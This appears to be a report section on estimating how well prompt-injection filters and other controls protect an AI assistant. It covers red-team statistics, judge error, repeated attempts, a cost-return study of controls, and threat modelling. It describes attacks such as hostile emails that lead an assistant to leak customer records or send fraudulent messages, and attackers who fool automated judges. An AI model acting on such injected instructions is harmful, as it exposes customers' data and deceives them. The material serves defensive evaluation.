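Somebody or something has to decide whether each attack succeeded. In large tests this judge is usually a program, often another language model, and it makes two kinds of error. Let t be the share of real successes it recognises and f the share of failures it wrongly marks as successes. If the true success rate is α, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is:

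Measured rate = tα + f(1 − α)

Suppose the filter cuts the attack success rate from 20% to 2%, and the judge correctly counts 95% of successes (t) but also counts 5% of failures as successes (f). The measured rates will be about 23% and 6.8%, so a 90% reduction will look like a 70% reduction. False positives cause nearly all of the distortion, because with the filter on, 49 attacks fail for every one that succeeds. If f were zero, both rates would shrink by the same factor and the measured reduction would still be 90%.

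A team that knows t and f can reverse the formula: α = (measured rate − f) / (t − f). To find t and f, people have to label a separate sample of outcomes by hand for each version of the deployment. Knowing only the judge's overall accuracy isn't enough to correct the measured rate. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. A filter could cause the same problem if it adds a warning to the assistant's replies and the judge misreads the warning.

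An adaptive attacker keeps whatever scores well, so it may find text that fools the automated judge instead of the assistant. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. Anthropic used a language model to grade the browser attacks in its November 2025 tests and found that it missed almost no real successes but sometimes raised false alarms. Anthropic therefore called the results conservative, which is fair for the success rates themselves. For its 2026 browser tests, it switched to a program that checks what happened in the test environment. The team could do something similar by planting a fake customer record and searching outgoing mail for it.

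The result of an exact check still depends on what it looks for. Jain and colleagues counted 108 successes in 945 contests when their program checked mainly the specified parts of each output, and 152 when it looked for protected text anywhere, including in refusals. The count for Opus 4.6 rose from 25 to 48 out of 315, while the count for GPT-5.4 rose only from 30 to 34, which reversed the order of the two models. The narrower check missed some real disclosures, but the broader one included cases where the model only repeated text that the attacker had supplied. More trials would not settle which count to use, because the two checks define success differently.

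### Repeated attempts

The last step is to combine the individual outcomes into a rate, where the number of attempts can matter more than anything else. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to a control that cuts p from 20% to 2%.

| Attempts | At least one success without the control | At least one success with the control | Share removed |
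|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 90% |
| 10 | 89% | 18% | 80% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 87% | 13% |

All three reductions are correct. In 100 attempts, the control still cuts the expected number of successes from 20 to 2, so 90% is the right figure if each success causes a separate loss of the same size. If one success is enough to steal the whole customer database, 13% is more accurate.

In Anthropic's November 2025 results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking, safeguards for computer use lowered the success rate of single attack attempts from 14.2% to 9.1%. But within 200 attempts, the attacker reached 85.7% of its goals without safeguards and 92.9% with them. That difference is probably one test case out of 14 and may well be chance, but the safeguards clearly did little against an attacker with 200 tries.

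Success rates based on different numbers of attempts measure different things, but published comparisons sometimes mix them. Chouldechova and colleagues found that Huang and colleagues had compared two jailbreak methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% counted a request as successful if the best of 392 responses succeeded, while the 31% came from a single response per request.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of that study on two of Meta's Llama 2 models to see how much repeating a request could achieve by itself. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings, which mainly changed how randomly the model picks its words. Under nearly all settings, about 20% of single responses succeeded, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the randomness. More random settings lowered the success probability of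 many requests but raised that of others slightly above zero, which made those requests much more likely to succeed at least once in 49 tries.

They then sent the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, without a jailbreak, and got at least one success for 83% of them. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for single responses from that model, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries. The judges weren't identical, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Still, most of the best method's success may come from the repeated tries rather than the jailbreak.

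### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. We can check these assumptions against results for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Gray Swan tested the model with attacks developed by thousands of expert testers, choosing those that had worked against several models. The success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10 and 63.0% after 100. With a 4.7% chance per attempt, the formula gives 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100.

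The most likely reason for the gap is that some goals are much harder to reach than others, so 4.7% is an average of very different probabilities. Suppose these attacks can never achieve 37% of the goals, and each attempt at the others succeeds 7.5% of the time. The average success rate is then 4.7% for a single attempt, and the predicted rates are 34% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Other mixtures of easy and hard goals might fit as well, so this doesn't prove that 37% of goals are safe.

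Later results show the unevenness directly. In Anthropic's July 2026 computer-use tests of Opus 5 with thinking and without safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. All the successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, each of which was attacked 200 times. If the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, attacks would have succeeded at least once in about two-thirds of them. A company with results like these has reason to find out what is different about that scenario before spending money on a general filter.

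Unevenness also makes it risky to estimate the effect of many attempts from a few. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats each request's success probability as a draw from a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. It fits the distribution to a small number of attempts per request, then predicts the success rate for a larger number. This is better than assuming independent attempts with one average probability, but the prediction depends on the distribution's shape. A beta distribution that matches the Opus 4.5 results at 1 and 100 attempts predicts 84% after 1,000 attempts, while the simple mixture above predicts 63%. The mixture fits better at 10 attempts, where the measured rate is 33.6% and the beta distribution gives about 27%, but it may not hold at 1,000.

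Attackers can, however, learn from each failure and improve the next attempt. In the main experiment by Jain and colleagues, 0% of attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in the first round and 7.9% succeeded within 15 rounds. The rates were 0% and 9.5% for GPT-5.4, and 1.0% and 16.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These increases don't prove that the attackers learned, because a constant chance of about 0.5% per round would also produce roughly 8% over 15 rounds. A separate comparison, also limited to 15 attempts, provides better evidence. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that couldn't see them won none.

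For Opus 5, Anthropic reported results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Without added safeguards, the attack success rate was 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after 15, down from 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. If its attempts had been independent, the rate after 15 would have been about 38%. The 2.0% for Opus 5 can't be compared with the 63.0% for Opus 4.5, because both the attacks and the number of attempts changed. Anthropic had retired the older benchmark after its models came close to a perfect score.

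### What zero successes show

If each of n independent, representative trials succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 129 trials, that chance falls to 5% when p is about 2.3%, so zero successes gives a 95% upper bound of about 2.3% on p. When no trial succeeds, this bound is approximately 3/n, so a bound of 1% requires about 300 trials and a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000. A small test with no successes rules out very little. Using a slightly different formula, Jain and colleagues calculate that no successes in five contests is compatible with a true rate as high as 43%.

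The number 129 comes from Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5, in which no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios with auto mode on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* described this as a possible solution to the problem but noted that the zero holds only with auto mode. Each scenario included ten attempts, which tend to succeed or fail together, so counting 129 scenarios is safer than counting 1,290 trials, which would give a bound of 0.23%. The 2.3% is then a bound on the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed.

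Even the 129 scenarios may not be independent. Professional testers wrote the attacks, and attacks by the same person are likely to resemble one another. If auto mode detects a feature that many of them share, the test contains fewer than 129 independent pieces of evidence and the real bound is higher.

The scenarios are also not a random sample of what a browser agent meets. Anthropic selected them so that the model would always see the attack, and used high-quality attacks, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing. But the test may have been too easy in another way. Opus 4.8 has the same success rates in the May and July results, which suggests that Anthropic reused attacks that testers had developed against Opus 4.7. The testers apparently did not adapt them to Opus 5 or to auto mode. The results of Nasr and colleagues show that a safeguard that stops existing attacks may not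 stop attackers who have had time to study it.

The test provides even weaker evidence of how much protection auto mode adds to Opus 5. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in only 11 of the 129 scenarios. By the same calculation, preventing all 11 is compatible with letting attacks through in up to 24% of such scenarios. The results for Claude Mythos 5 are more informative because auto mode reduced the number of scenarios with successful attacks from 71 to none, which lowers that bound to about 4%.

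### Fixed tests as a check for regressions

Suppliers can reply that fixed tests are still worth running. They cost little to run, give every version of a product the same attacks, and can catch a regression, meaning a change that makes a control worse. If the filter blocked 90 of 100 test emails last month and blocks 60 of the same emails after an update, the team can tell that something has gone wrong without using an adaptive attacker.

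Jain and colleagues saved the attack messages from 62 successful contests and replayed them three times against each of three models. The saved attacks succeeded in 125 of 186 trials (67%) against the model they had originally beaten, and in 44 of 372 trials (12%) against the other two models.

The 67% supports reusing saved attacks on an unchanged system, but it also means that about a third of them will fail on any one replay by chance. A team that replays 60 attacks known to work once each should expect about 40 to succeed, even if the system has not changed. It should therefore replay the whole set several times before a change and compare later results with the average of those replays.

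Given the 12% figure, a company that switched models and replayed its saved attacks would probably see far fewer of them succeed, even if the new model were just as vulnerable to attacks written for it. The size of the fall also depends on the direction of the switch. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks that had beaten Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

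So the suppliers are right that a fixed test can reveal regressions, and a rise in successful attacks is a good reason to investigate. But fewer successes, or none, are weak evidence of safety. The test also becomes less useful if developers tune the filter on it, because the filter may then learn those particular emails. Nasr and colleagues found that defences reporting near-zero success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. The team can keep running the supplier's 100 emails after every update, but to estimate p it needs new attacks from someone who is trying to beat the filter.

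## Turning tests and incident records into an estimate of loss

Testing gives the company's team a value for p, the probability that an attempt succeeds. To put a dollar value on the filter, the team also needs N, the number of attempts a year, and M, the loss per success. It can't learn either by attacking a copy of the assistant. *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems* (Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings, 2025) converts test results into dollars anyway, and includes enough detail for anyone to redo the calculations.

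### From attack counts to dollars

Moulton and colleagues built a system that answers questions from a store of documents. Software finds the documents most similar to a question and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. The store held 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers. The model was a small, 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

They attacked this system with Garak, a program that sends prepared attacks and scores the replies. Some attacks asked for personal data. Others placed instructions in the user's own message (direct prompt injection) or in retrieved text (latent injection). "Divergence" attacks tried to make the model repeat text supplied by the attacker. In "attack generation", a second model wrote prompts meant to cause particular failures.

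Garak ran the same attacks on the unprotected system and on the system with each of three controls:

- **Access control** checks the attributes of the user and the request before the system retrieves any documents.
- **Redaction** uses Microsoft's Presidio software to find names and numbers in the retrieved documents and replace them before the model sees them.
- **Guardrails**, here NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, compare the finished answer with a file of rules and replace answers that break one.

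The table gives the number of successful attacks. The last column is calculated from the study's loss assumptions.

| Attack | Trials | No control | Access control | Redaction | Guardrails | Average loss per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | $185,000 |
| Latent injection | 160 | 160 | 18 | 160 | 160 | $73,667 |
| Direct prompt injection | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 | $53,667 |
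| Divergence | 180 | 138 | 146 | 138 | 143 | $3,700 |
| Attack generation | 25 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | $35,167 |

Moulton and colleagues converted each count into a probability with Laplace's rule of succession. For s successes in n trials, the rule gives:

Estimated probability of success = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the test, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the results. The estimate is therefore never exactly 0% or 100%. For 50 trials, it is 98% if all succeed and 1.9% if none do.

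They used triangular distributions for the size of a loss. A triangular distribution needs only a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, and its probability rises linearly from the minimum to the most likely value, then falls linearly to the maximum. For leaked personal data, those values were $5,000, $50,000 and $500,000. The distribution's average is the average of these three values, $185,000, which is nearly four times the "most likely" loss. That average comes mostly from the maximum, which is probably the hardest of the three to estimate. Moulton and colleagues say that the values come from IBM's 2024 report on data breaches but don't explain how they derived them.

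They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs. Each of the 10,000 trials simulated whether the attack succeeded, using the estimated probability, and if it did, drew a random loss from the triangle. The average loss over all trials is the expected loss. The share of trials with a loss above a given amount estimates the chance of exceeding that amount, and plotting this share for every amount produces a loss exceedance curve. With the study's inputs, one attack on personal data has about a 28% chance of costing more than $250,000 without a control and about a 0.5% chance with redaction.

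Adding up the expected losses from the five kinds of attack gives $313,712 per attack scenario for the unprotected system. Access control lowers this by 94%, to $18,966, redaction by 57%, to $134,425, and guardrails by less than 1%, to $312,256. Moulton and colleagues divided each reduction by the cost of the control, which they set at $30,000 a year for all three, and called the result the return on control. It was 5.97 for redaction, 0.05 for guardrails and 9.83 for access control, which means that each dollar spent on access control would prevent $9.83 of losses.

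### Which results survive a change of inputs

Each expected loss is the probability of success times the average loss, so it can be checked with a calculator. For personal data without a control, 51/52 × $185,000 is $181,442, and the simulation gave $181,223. The simulation is needed for the exceedance curves, but it only adds a little random error to the returns.

That error accounts for the whole return on guardrails. With guardrails on, no kind of attack succeeded less often, and divergence succeeded five more times, so the expected loss should have risen by about $100. In the simulation, the loss from personal data fell by $1,146, even though all 50 attacks succeeded both with and without guardrails. An average of 10,000 draws from that loss distribution is typically off by about that much. Moulton and colleagues also conclude that guardrails did not measurably reduce risk in the configuration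 they tested, and they limit the conclusion to that configuration.

The result for access control has a bigger problem, because Moulton and colleagues modelled the control by making the personal data unreachable during retrieval. This set-up guaranteed zero leaks in the 50 attempts, so the result is little evidence of how well a real access control system would work. The test also had no legitimate users who needed the records. In deployment B, the assistant's account has permission to read every customer record, so an access check on that account would pass even when the assistant was following a stranger's instructions.

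The fall in direct prompt injection from 500 successes to none is harder to explain, because those instructions arrive in the user's message rather than in the document store. In the study's description of its method, the rest of the system works as before, but in its discussion of the results, access control denies or rewrites requests before they reach the model. Blocking requests would explain the fall. But divergence attacks also arrive in requests, and they succeeded slightly more often with access control than without it. The explanation matters because access control's lead over redaction comes from the two kinds of injection. On personal data alone, the returns on access control and redaction are almost equal, at 5.94 and 5.89.

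Moulton and colleagues also assumed that the controls cost the same, so that any difference in return would come from their effects. That is sensible in an experiment, but a company would pay different prices, and access control may require someone to label every document and keep every user's attributes up to date. If redaction costs $30,000 a year, access control has the higher return only if it costs less than about $49,000.

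The most serious gap is that Moulton and colleagues leave out the number of attacks, which the FAIR Institute's *FAIR Cyber Risk Management Framework* (2025) includes. Their $313,712 is the expected loss if the system faces one attack of each kind, while the $30,000 is a cost per year. Dividing one by the other is valid only if each kind of attack happens exactly once a year, an assumption they do not state. If each kind happens once in ten years, the return on access control is 0.98, so the control costs slightly more than it saves.

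The next table recalculates the returns by exact multiplication, changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Access control | Redaction | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 9.83 | 5.97 | 0.05 |
| Exact multiplication, same inputs | 9.81 | 5.97 | 0.00 |
| One attack of each kind every ten years | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Losses from leaked personal data ten times smaller | 4.48 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
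| Access control has no effect on injection | 5.88 | 5.97 | 0.00 |
| Access control costs $60,000 a year | 4.91 | 5.97 | 0.00 |

Only the result for guardrails holds in every row. Access control ranks above redaction in the first four rows and below it in the last two. If access control failed against half of all attacks, perhaps because of a mistake in its policy, its return would also halve, and redaction would again rank above it. Whether either control is worth buying depends mainly on a frequency that nobody measured.

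The 94% reduction is more reliable than the dollar figures because an error that multiplies every loss or every frequency by the same factor doesn't change it. But it depends on the injection results, and without them it drops to 56%.

Two further assumptions affect all the rows. Moulton and colleagues treat every reply that Garak flags as a loss, so an injection costs $53,667 on average even if it only made the model print a sentence the attacker chose. Nearly every attack worked on their small, unprotected model, so the controls had an unusually large loss to remove.

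### What the formula does with zero successes

Laplace's rule can make a control look much better or worse depending on the size of the test. With no successes in 10 trials, the estimated probability is 1/12, or 8.3%. With no successes in 1,000 trials, it is 1/1,002, or 0.1%.

Suppose no attack gets past the filter on the company's copy of deployment B. With ten attempts a year and $200,000 per success, as before, the estimated residual risk is about $167,000 a year after 10 trials and $2,000 a year after 1,000. The filter is the same in both cases, but after the smaller test, most of the estimated loss comes from the imaginary success that the formula adds.

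Moulton and colleagues describe the rule as conservative, which is true for a control that no attack got past. But the rule pulls every estimate towards 50%, so it also lowers the estimated loss without the control when every attack succeeds. Both effects make the control look less effective. In their study, the number of trials hardly changes the return on access control, which would have been about 9.0 with 10 personal-data trials and 10.0 with 1,000. It matters more for the remaining loss, which would have been about $31,000 with 10 trials and $16,000 with 1,000. The team should never report a residual risk calculated from zero successes without giving the number of trials.

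### Why protected firms can report more incidents

Ideally, the missing frequencies and losses would come from records of what happened to organisations with and without a control. Researchers have studied such records for conventional security, and a simple comparison of the two groups often gives the wrong answer.

Consider 1,000 firms that attackers target heavily and 1,000 that they mostly ignore. Suppose a control halves the yearly chance of an incident in both groups, from 40% to 20% in the targeted firms and from 4% to 2% in the others. Targeted firms have more reason to buy it, so 800 of them do, compared with 200 of the others. The 1,000 firms with the control then have 160 + 4 = 164 incidents, and the 1,000 without it have 80 + 32 = 112. The firms with the control have 46% more incidents, even though it halved the risk for every firm that bought it.

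*SoK* (Woods and Böhme, 2021), a survey of research on cyber risk, describes a causal model that separates the effects mixed together here. In the model, a firm's losses depend on its security, its exposure and the threat it faces. Researchers can't observe these factors directly, so they have to infer each one from several indicators, such as how quickly a firm installs updates (for security) or how many servers it has (for exposure). Woods and Böhme show that when simple statistics leave out threat and exposure, higher security spending, or even installing updates, can be associated with more compromises. In studies that account for threat and exposure, security does help explain which firms are compromised, especially when researchers use several indicators of it.

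Timing causes similar problems, because many firms buy security after an incident. Detection does too, since a company that installs better monitoring may record more incidents simply because it notices them. Comparisons between AI deployments would have the same problems. The company in the example has far more reason to put a filter on deployment B than on deployment A, so comparing their incidents would probably make the filter look harmful.

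### An attempt to isolate cause and effect

In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to get round these problems with a compulsory survey of Israeli firms. The survey asked which of 20 controls each firm used and whether it had needed to handle a cyber attack in the past 12 months. In a conventional regression on 993 firms, each extra control was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher probability of an incident, after allowing for the firm's size, industry and use of cloud services.

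Gandal and colleagues then used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how many controls a firm adopts but has no other connection to its incidents. Their instrument was whether a firm said it had fully implemented a government security directive issued in June 2017, about two years before the earliest incidents covered by the survey. Firms that said they had used 15.8 controls on average, and 42% of them reported an incident. The other firms used 14.7 controls on average, and 49% reported one. If the extra 1.1 controls account for the whole difference of seven points, each control lowers the probability of an incident by about six points. After adjusting for the firms' other characteristics, they estimated a reduction of 4.7 points per control, whereas the estimate without the instrument had linked more controls to more incidents.

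Their most striking estimate concerns six basic controls, including installing updates promptly, two-factor authentication and encryption. For large, high-revenue firms that used e-commerce and cloud services, adopting all six lowered the estimated probability of an incident from 80% to 42%. This estimate is very imprecise, with a p-value of 0.09 and a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 81 percentage points to a rise of about 5.

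The instrument is also open to doubt. Gandal and colleagues interpret implementing the directive as a sign of vigilance, and they assume that vigilance affects incidents only through the controls a firm adopts. But a vigilant firm probably also configures its controls better and responds faster to warnings. The estimate would then include the benefits of this extra care and exaggerate the effect of adopting more controls. Gandal and colleagues expect their estimate to understate the effect, because some firms may have implemented the directive because of an incident, which would make the controls look less effective than they are. Nobody knows which error is larger.

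The company cannot convert 80% and 42% into expected losses either, because the survey counted both successful breaches and attack attempts that a firm had to handle. Only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm. The study also gives no separate result for any single control.

### What 18 field studies found

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviews 18 studies, 11 of them from industry, of real organisations facing real attackers. The most effective measure was reducing what attackers can reach, for example by closing unused network ports. Installing updates quickly came second.

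The results for multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity, are the most useful for judging the filter. It reduced the risk of compromise by 99% on individual Microsoft accounts. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven controls across whole organisations, multi-factor authentication had the weakest association with fewer insurance claims. Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations may apply it inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients may face attackers skilled enough to bypass it. The filter could similarly be less effective in deployment B than on test emails, especially if some messages reach the assistant without passing through it.

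Differences between firms may also explain part of the results. In one of the studies, organisations with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom in 69% of ransomware incidents, compared with 81% for organisations without it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help restore encrypted files, so the firms that had it were probably better run in other ways. In a study of insurance claims, that could easily look like an effect of the control.

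Exposure can matter far more than any control. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and dozens of security indicators together explained another 3%. If AI deployments are similar, the amount of untrusted content an agent reads may predict its incidents better than the choice of filter.

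Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has one. This makes the main assumption of Gandal and colleagues harder to accept, and it means that an average effect measured across many firms is a poor guide to how well one company's filter works. Woods and Seymour add that few of the studies were designed to establish causes, that researchers tend to study what they can easily measure from outside, and that vendors are unlikely to publish studies showing that their own products don't work.

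Data on the size of losses are no better. According to the Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs*, firms underreport incidents, some failures go unnoticed, and indirect costs are hard to trace. When US government auditors criticised the 2023 national cybersecurity strategy for lacking outcome measures, the White House office responsible replied that such measures "do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general".

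### Records for AI deployments

None of the controls that Woods and Seymour rank is specific to AI systems, so applying their percentages to a prompt injection filter would be guesswork. A comparable record for AI would need to list, for each of many deployments, the controls, the amount of untrusted content the system read, the incidents and what they cost. Individual cases can't provide this. When PromptArmor's researchers extracted files from Claude Cowork, they proved that an attack path existed, but their result doesn't show how often anyone tries such an attack or how often it fails.

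The company can at least keep its own records. Suppose deployment B runs for a year with the filter on, faces ten attempts, and has no incidents. Suppose also that each attempt has a 10% chance of success if the filter works and a 20% chance if it does nothing. The probability of a year without incidents is then 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, if the filter works, and 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, if it does nothing. The result is about three times as likely with a working filter, so a team that gave the two possibilities even odds at the start of the year should now be about 76% confident that the filter works.

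That calculation assumes the company notices every successful attack. If it notices only half, the two probabilities become 60% and 35%, and the team's confidence should rise only to about 63%, because poor monitoring makes years without recorded incidents even weaker evidence.

The team can learn more from events that happen more often. The filter's log records how many emails it blocked, and people can inspect a random sample of the blocked and the delivered emails to see how many were attacks. The team can then estimate N for ordinary attackers within weeks. This method won't show how often a skilled attacker will target the company. Such attacks may be rare and may still account for most of the expected loss.

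### Asking experts for the missing values

Where there are no records, an estimate has to rely on judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report led by SaferAI, describes a careful way to collect that judgement. Its models estimate how much more damage criminals and governments could do to other organisations with the help of AI. The company could use the method but not the results, because the models don't cover the protection of an AI deployment.

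Murray and colleagues built nine models, each covering one type of attack, such as ransomware against a small business. The expected yearly damage in each model depends on the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the harm per success. Multiplying the first two gives N, the total number of attempts. To estimate the probability of success, Murray and colleagues split each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assumed that the attacker must complete every step. If an attack has four steps, and each has a 70% chance of success once the previous step has succeeded, the whole attack succeeds 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

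They connected these quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities with arrows leading to it. The arrows start from scores on two tests of AI hacking ability. If a new AI model scores higher, the network recalculates the attackers' chances of success at each step and the total damage.

Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity specialists to estimate the values, and nine agreed. For each value, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their disagreements in a workshop and gave a second set of estimates. The ransomware model alone required 50 estimates from each expert. According to SaferAI's post on the project, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

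To combine the answers, the program picks one expert at random, draws every value from that expert's ranges, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. Using one expert at a time keeps a pessimist's high estimates together. If the program mixed values from different experts, high and low estimates would partly cancel out, making the total look more certain than it is.

Because the other eight models needed thousands more estimates, Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences compound when quantities are multiplied, so if three quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 97% lower. The human experts' and the language model's estimates of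 the increase in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

The human experts had trouble judging their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should normally give a wide range, but some did this much more consistently than others. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the project had not yet compared its models with real incidents.

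The company's team could use the same approach on a smaller scale. Suppose its experts are 90% confident that deployment B faces between 2 and 50 attempts a year, that 10% to 40% of them would succeed without the filter, and that a success would cost between $40,000 and $1 million. The middle values are still 10 attempts, 20% and $200,000, so the middle estimate remains $400,000 a year. If the three quantities are independent and each follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary by large factors, the 90% range for the yearly loss runs from about $37,000 to $4.3 million. The average is $1.1 million, nearly three times the middle estimate, because a few combinations of very high values raise it. Reporting only the middle estimate would leave out both the wide range and the higher average.

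### The case for a number that may be wrong

There are good reasons to doubt that these estimates are valid. *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) surveyed a large share of the work on measuring security published between 1981 and 2008, including methods borrowed from economics and reliability engineering, and found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear" for systems in actual use. *An Investigation About the Absence of Validation on Security Quantification Methods* (Miani, Zarpelão and Mendes, 2015) found that researchers attempted validation more often when they measured something local and specific than when they measured a whole network or organisation. This is a reason to estimate the filter's effect on one attack path rather than the company's total AI risk.

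*Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2010) replied to Verendel by objecting to the standard of whether numbers can represent security *correctly*. It argued that no number correctly represents a person's health either, but many aspects of health are worth measuring. This is a fair point about measurements such as the share of emails a filter blocks. It is less helpful for an expected loss, because a company that bases its spending on that figure needs it to be at least roughly right.

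SaferAI's argument relies on the history of nuclear power. In 1975, the US nuclear regulator published its first systematic estimate of how likely reactor accidents were. Critics attacked the estimate, and the regulator withdrew part of its support in 1979. But the study had forced engineers to write down assumptions they had left unstated, and had identified seemingly minor faults as the main source of risk. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island developed from faults of that kind. The regulator later set numerical safety limits, including a core damage frequency below one in 10,000 per reactor-year.

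One commenter on SaferAI's post doubted that the comparison holds. The commenter thought that asking cybersecurity experts directly for the total damage would probably give a better estimate than multiplying their answers about attackers, steps and losses, partly because SaferAI's models treat these factors as independent, whereas the number of attacks may rise sharply once an attack becomes profitable. The same criticism applies to the calculation for deployment B. The commenter still wanted experts to explain their forecasts, with explicit models if they liked, so that others could audit them. The team could ask its experts for the total first and then for the separate factors. A large difference between the answers would show that the experts had left something out of one of them.

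Moulton and colleagues published their counts, loss ranges and costs, so a reader who disagrees with an input can replace it and see whether the conclusion changes. This kind of audit shows that access control's lead over redaction depends on an unexplained injection result and on equal prices. Nobody outside the project could have discovered this if the study had reported only that access control was "highly effective" and guardrails "ineffective".

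Explicit assumptions are also easier to update. Suppose the team believes, based on the supplier's tests, that 10% of attempts get past the filter and succeed, and gives that belief the same weight as 20 trials of its own. This is equivalent to starting with 2 successes in 20 trials, whereas Laplace's rule starts with 1 success in 2. A skilled tester then succeeds in 30 of 200 independent attempts. The new estimate is (2 + 30) / (20 + 200), or 14.5%, and the expected loss in deployment B with the filter on rises from $200,000 to about $291,000 a year. A colleague who trusts the supplier more might give the original belief the weight of 200 trials, which gives 12.5% and $250,000. The team and the colleague disagree about how much weight the supplier's tests deserve, and further testing will bring their estimates closer together.

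## Rating controls in words and mapping them to threats

If the team cannot defend a value for the number of attempts or the loss per success, it can still rate each risk as low, medium or high and write down its reasons. The team can use these ratings to choose which attack path to deal with first, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a filter that halves the attack success rate is worth its price.

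### The usual procedure, applied to deployment B

The work starts with threat modelling, which means listing what attackers could do to a system and how. In *STRIDESEA*, Jawad, Jaskolka and colleagues (2025) did this thoroughly for an online immunisation records system. They diagrammed how data moves through the system, listed five assets to protect, and weighted each by importance. They then used STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six kinds of threat, to produce 38 attack scenarios. The six are spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can trace), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining more access than allowed).

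The checklist helps because people tend to stop at the first attack they think of. For deployment B, the first attack is a stranger's email that makes the assistant send out customer records, which is information disclosure. Seeing "spoofing" on the list might remind the team that a hostile email could also make the assistant write to customers in the company's name.

For each path, the team notes which controls act on it. It rates likelihood and impact without the control, rates them again with the control in place, and records why. The levels need written definitions, such as these:

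- **Likelihood:** low is less than one successful attack a year, medium is one to ten, and high is more than ten.
- **Impact:** low is a loss below $10,000 per success, medium is $10,000 to $100,000, and high is $100,000 to $1 million.

The team only has to choose a band, which takes less evidence than estimating a value. A risk matrix then combines the two ratings into one.

| | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
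|---|---|---|---|
| **High likelihood** | Medium | High | High |
| **Medium likelihood** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Low likelihood** | Low | Low | Medium |

The next table shows part of the result for deployment B, with illustrative ratings.

| Attack path | Control | Risk before | Risk after | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email text makes the assistant send out customer records | Filter on email text | High | High | Attackers can reword the email |
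| Email text makes the assistant send out customer records | Access limited to the open case | High | Low | The assistant can reach only one customer's records |
| Text planted in a customer record makes the assistant send out other records | Filter on email text | Medium | Medium | The filter never reads customer records |
| Email text makes the assistant send a fraudulent message to a customer | Employee approves each message after reading it in full | Medium | Low | A careless approver could still let one through |

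The last column is the most useful part of the table. If the supplier extends the filter to customer records, the team can find the row that needs a new rating. A colleague who disagrees with a rating can also dispute the reason for it.

### What published maps supply

Several organisations publish maps that link controls to the threats they address, and the team can use them to find controls it has overlooked.

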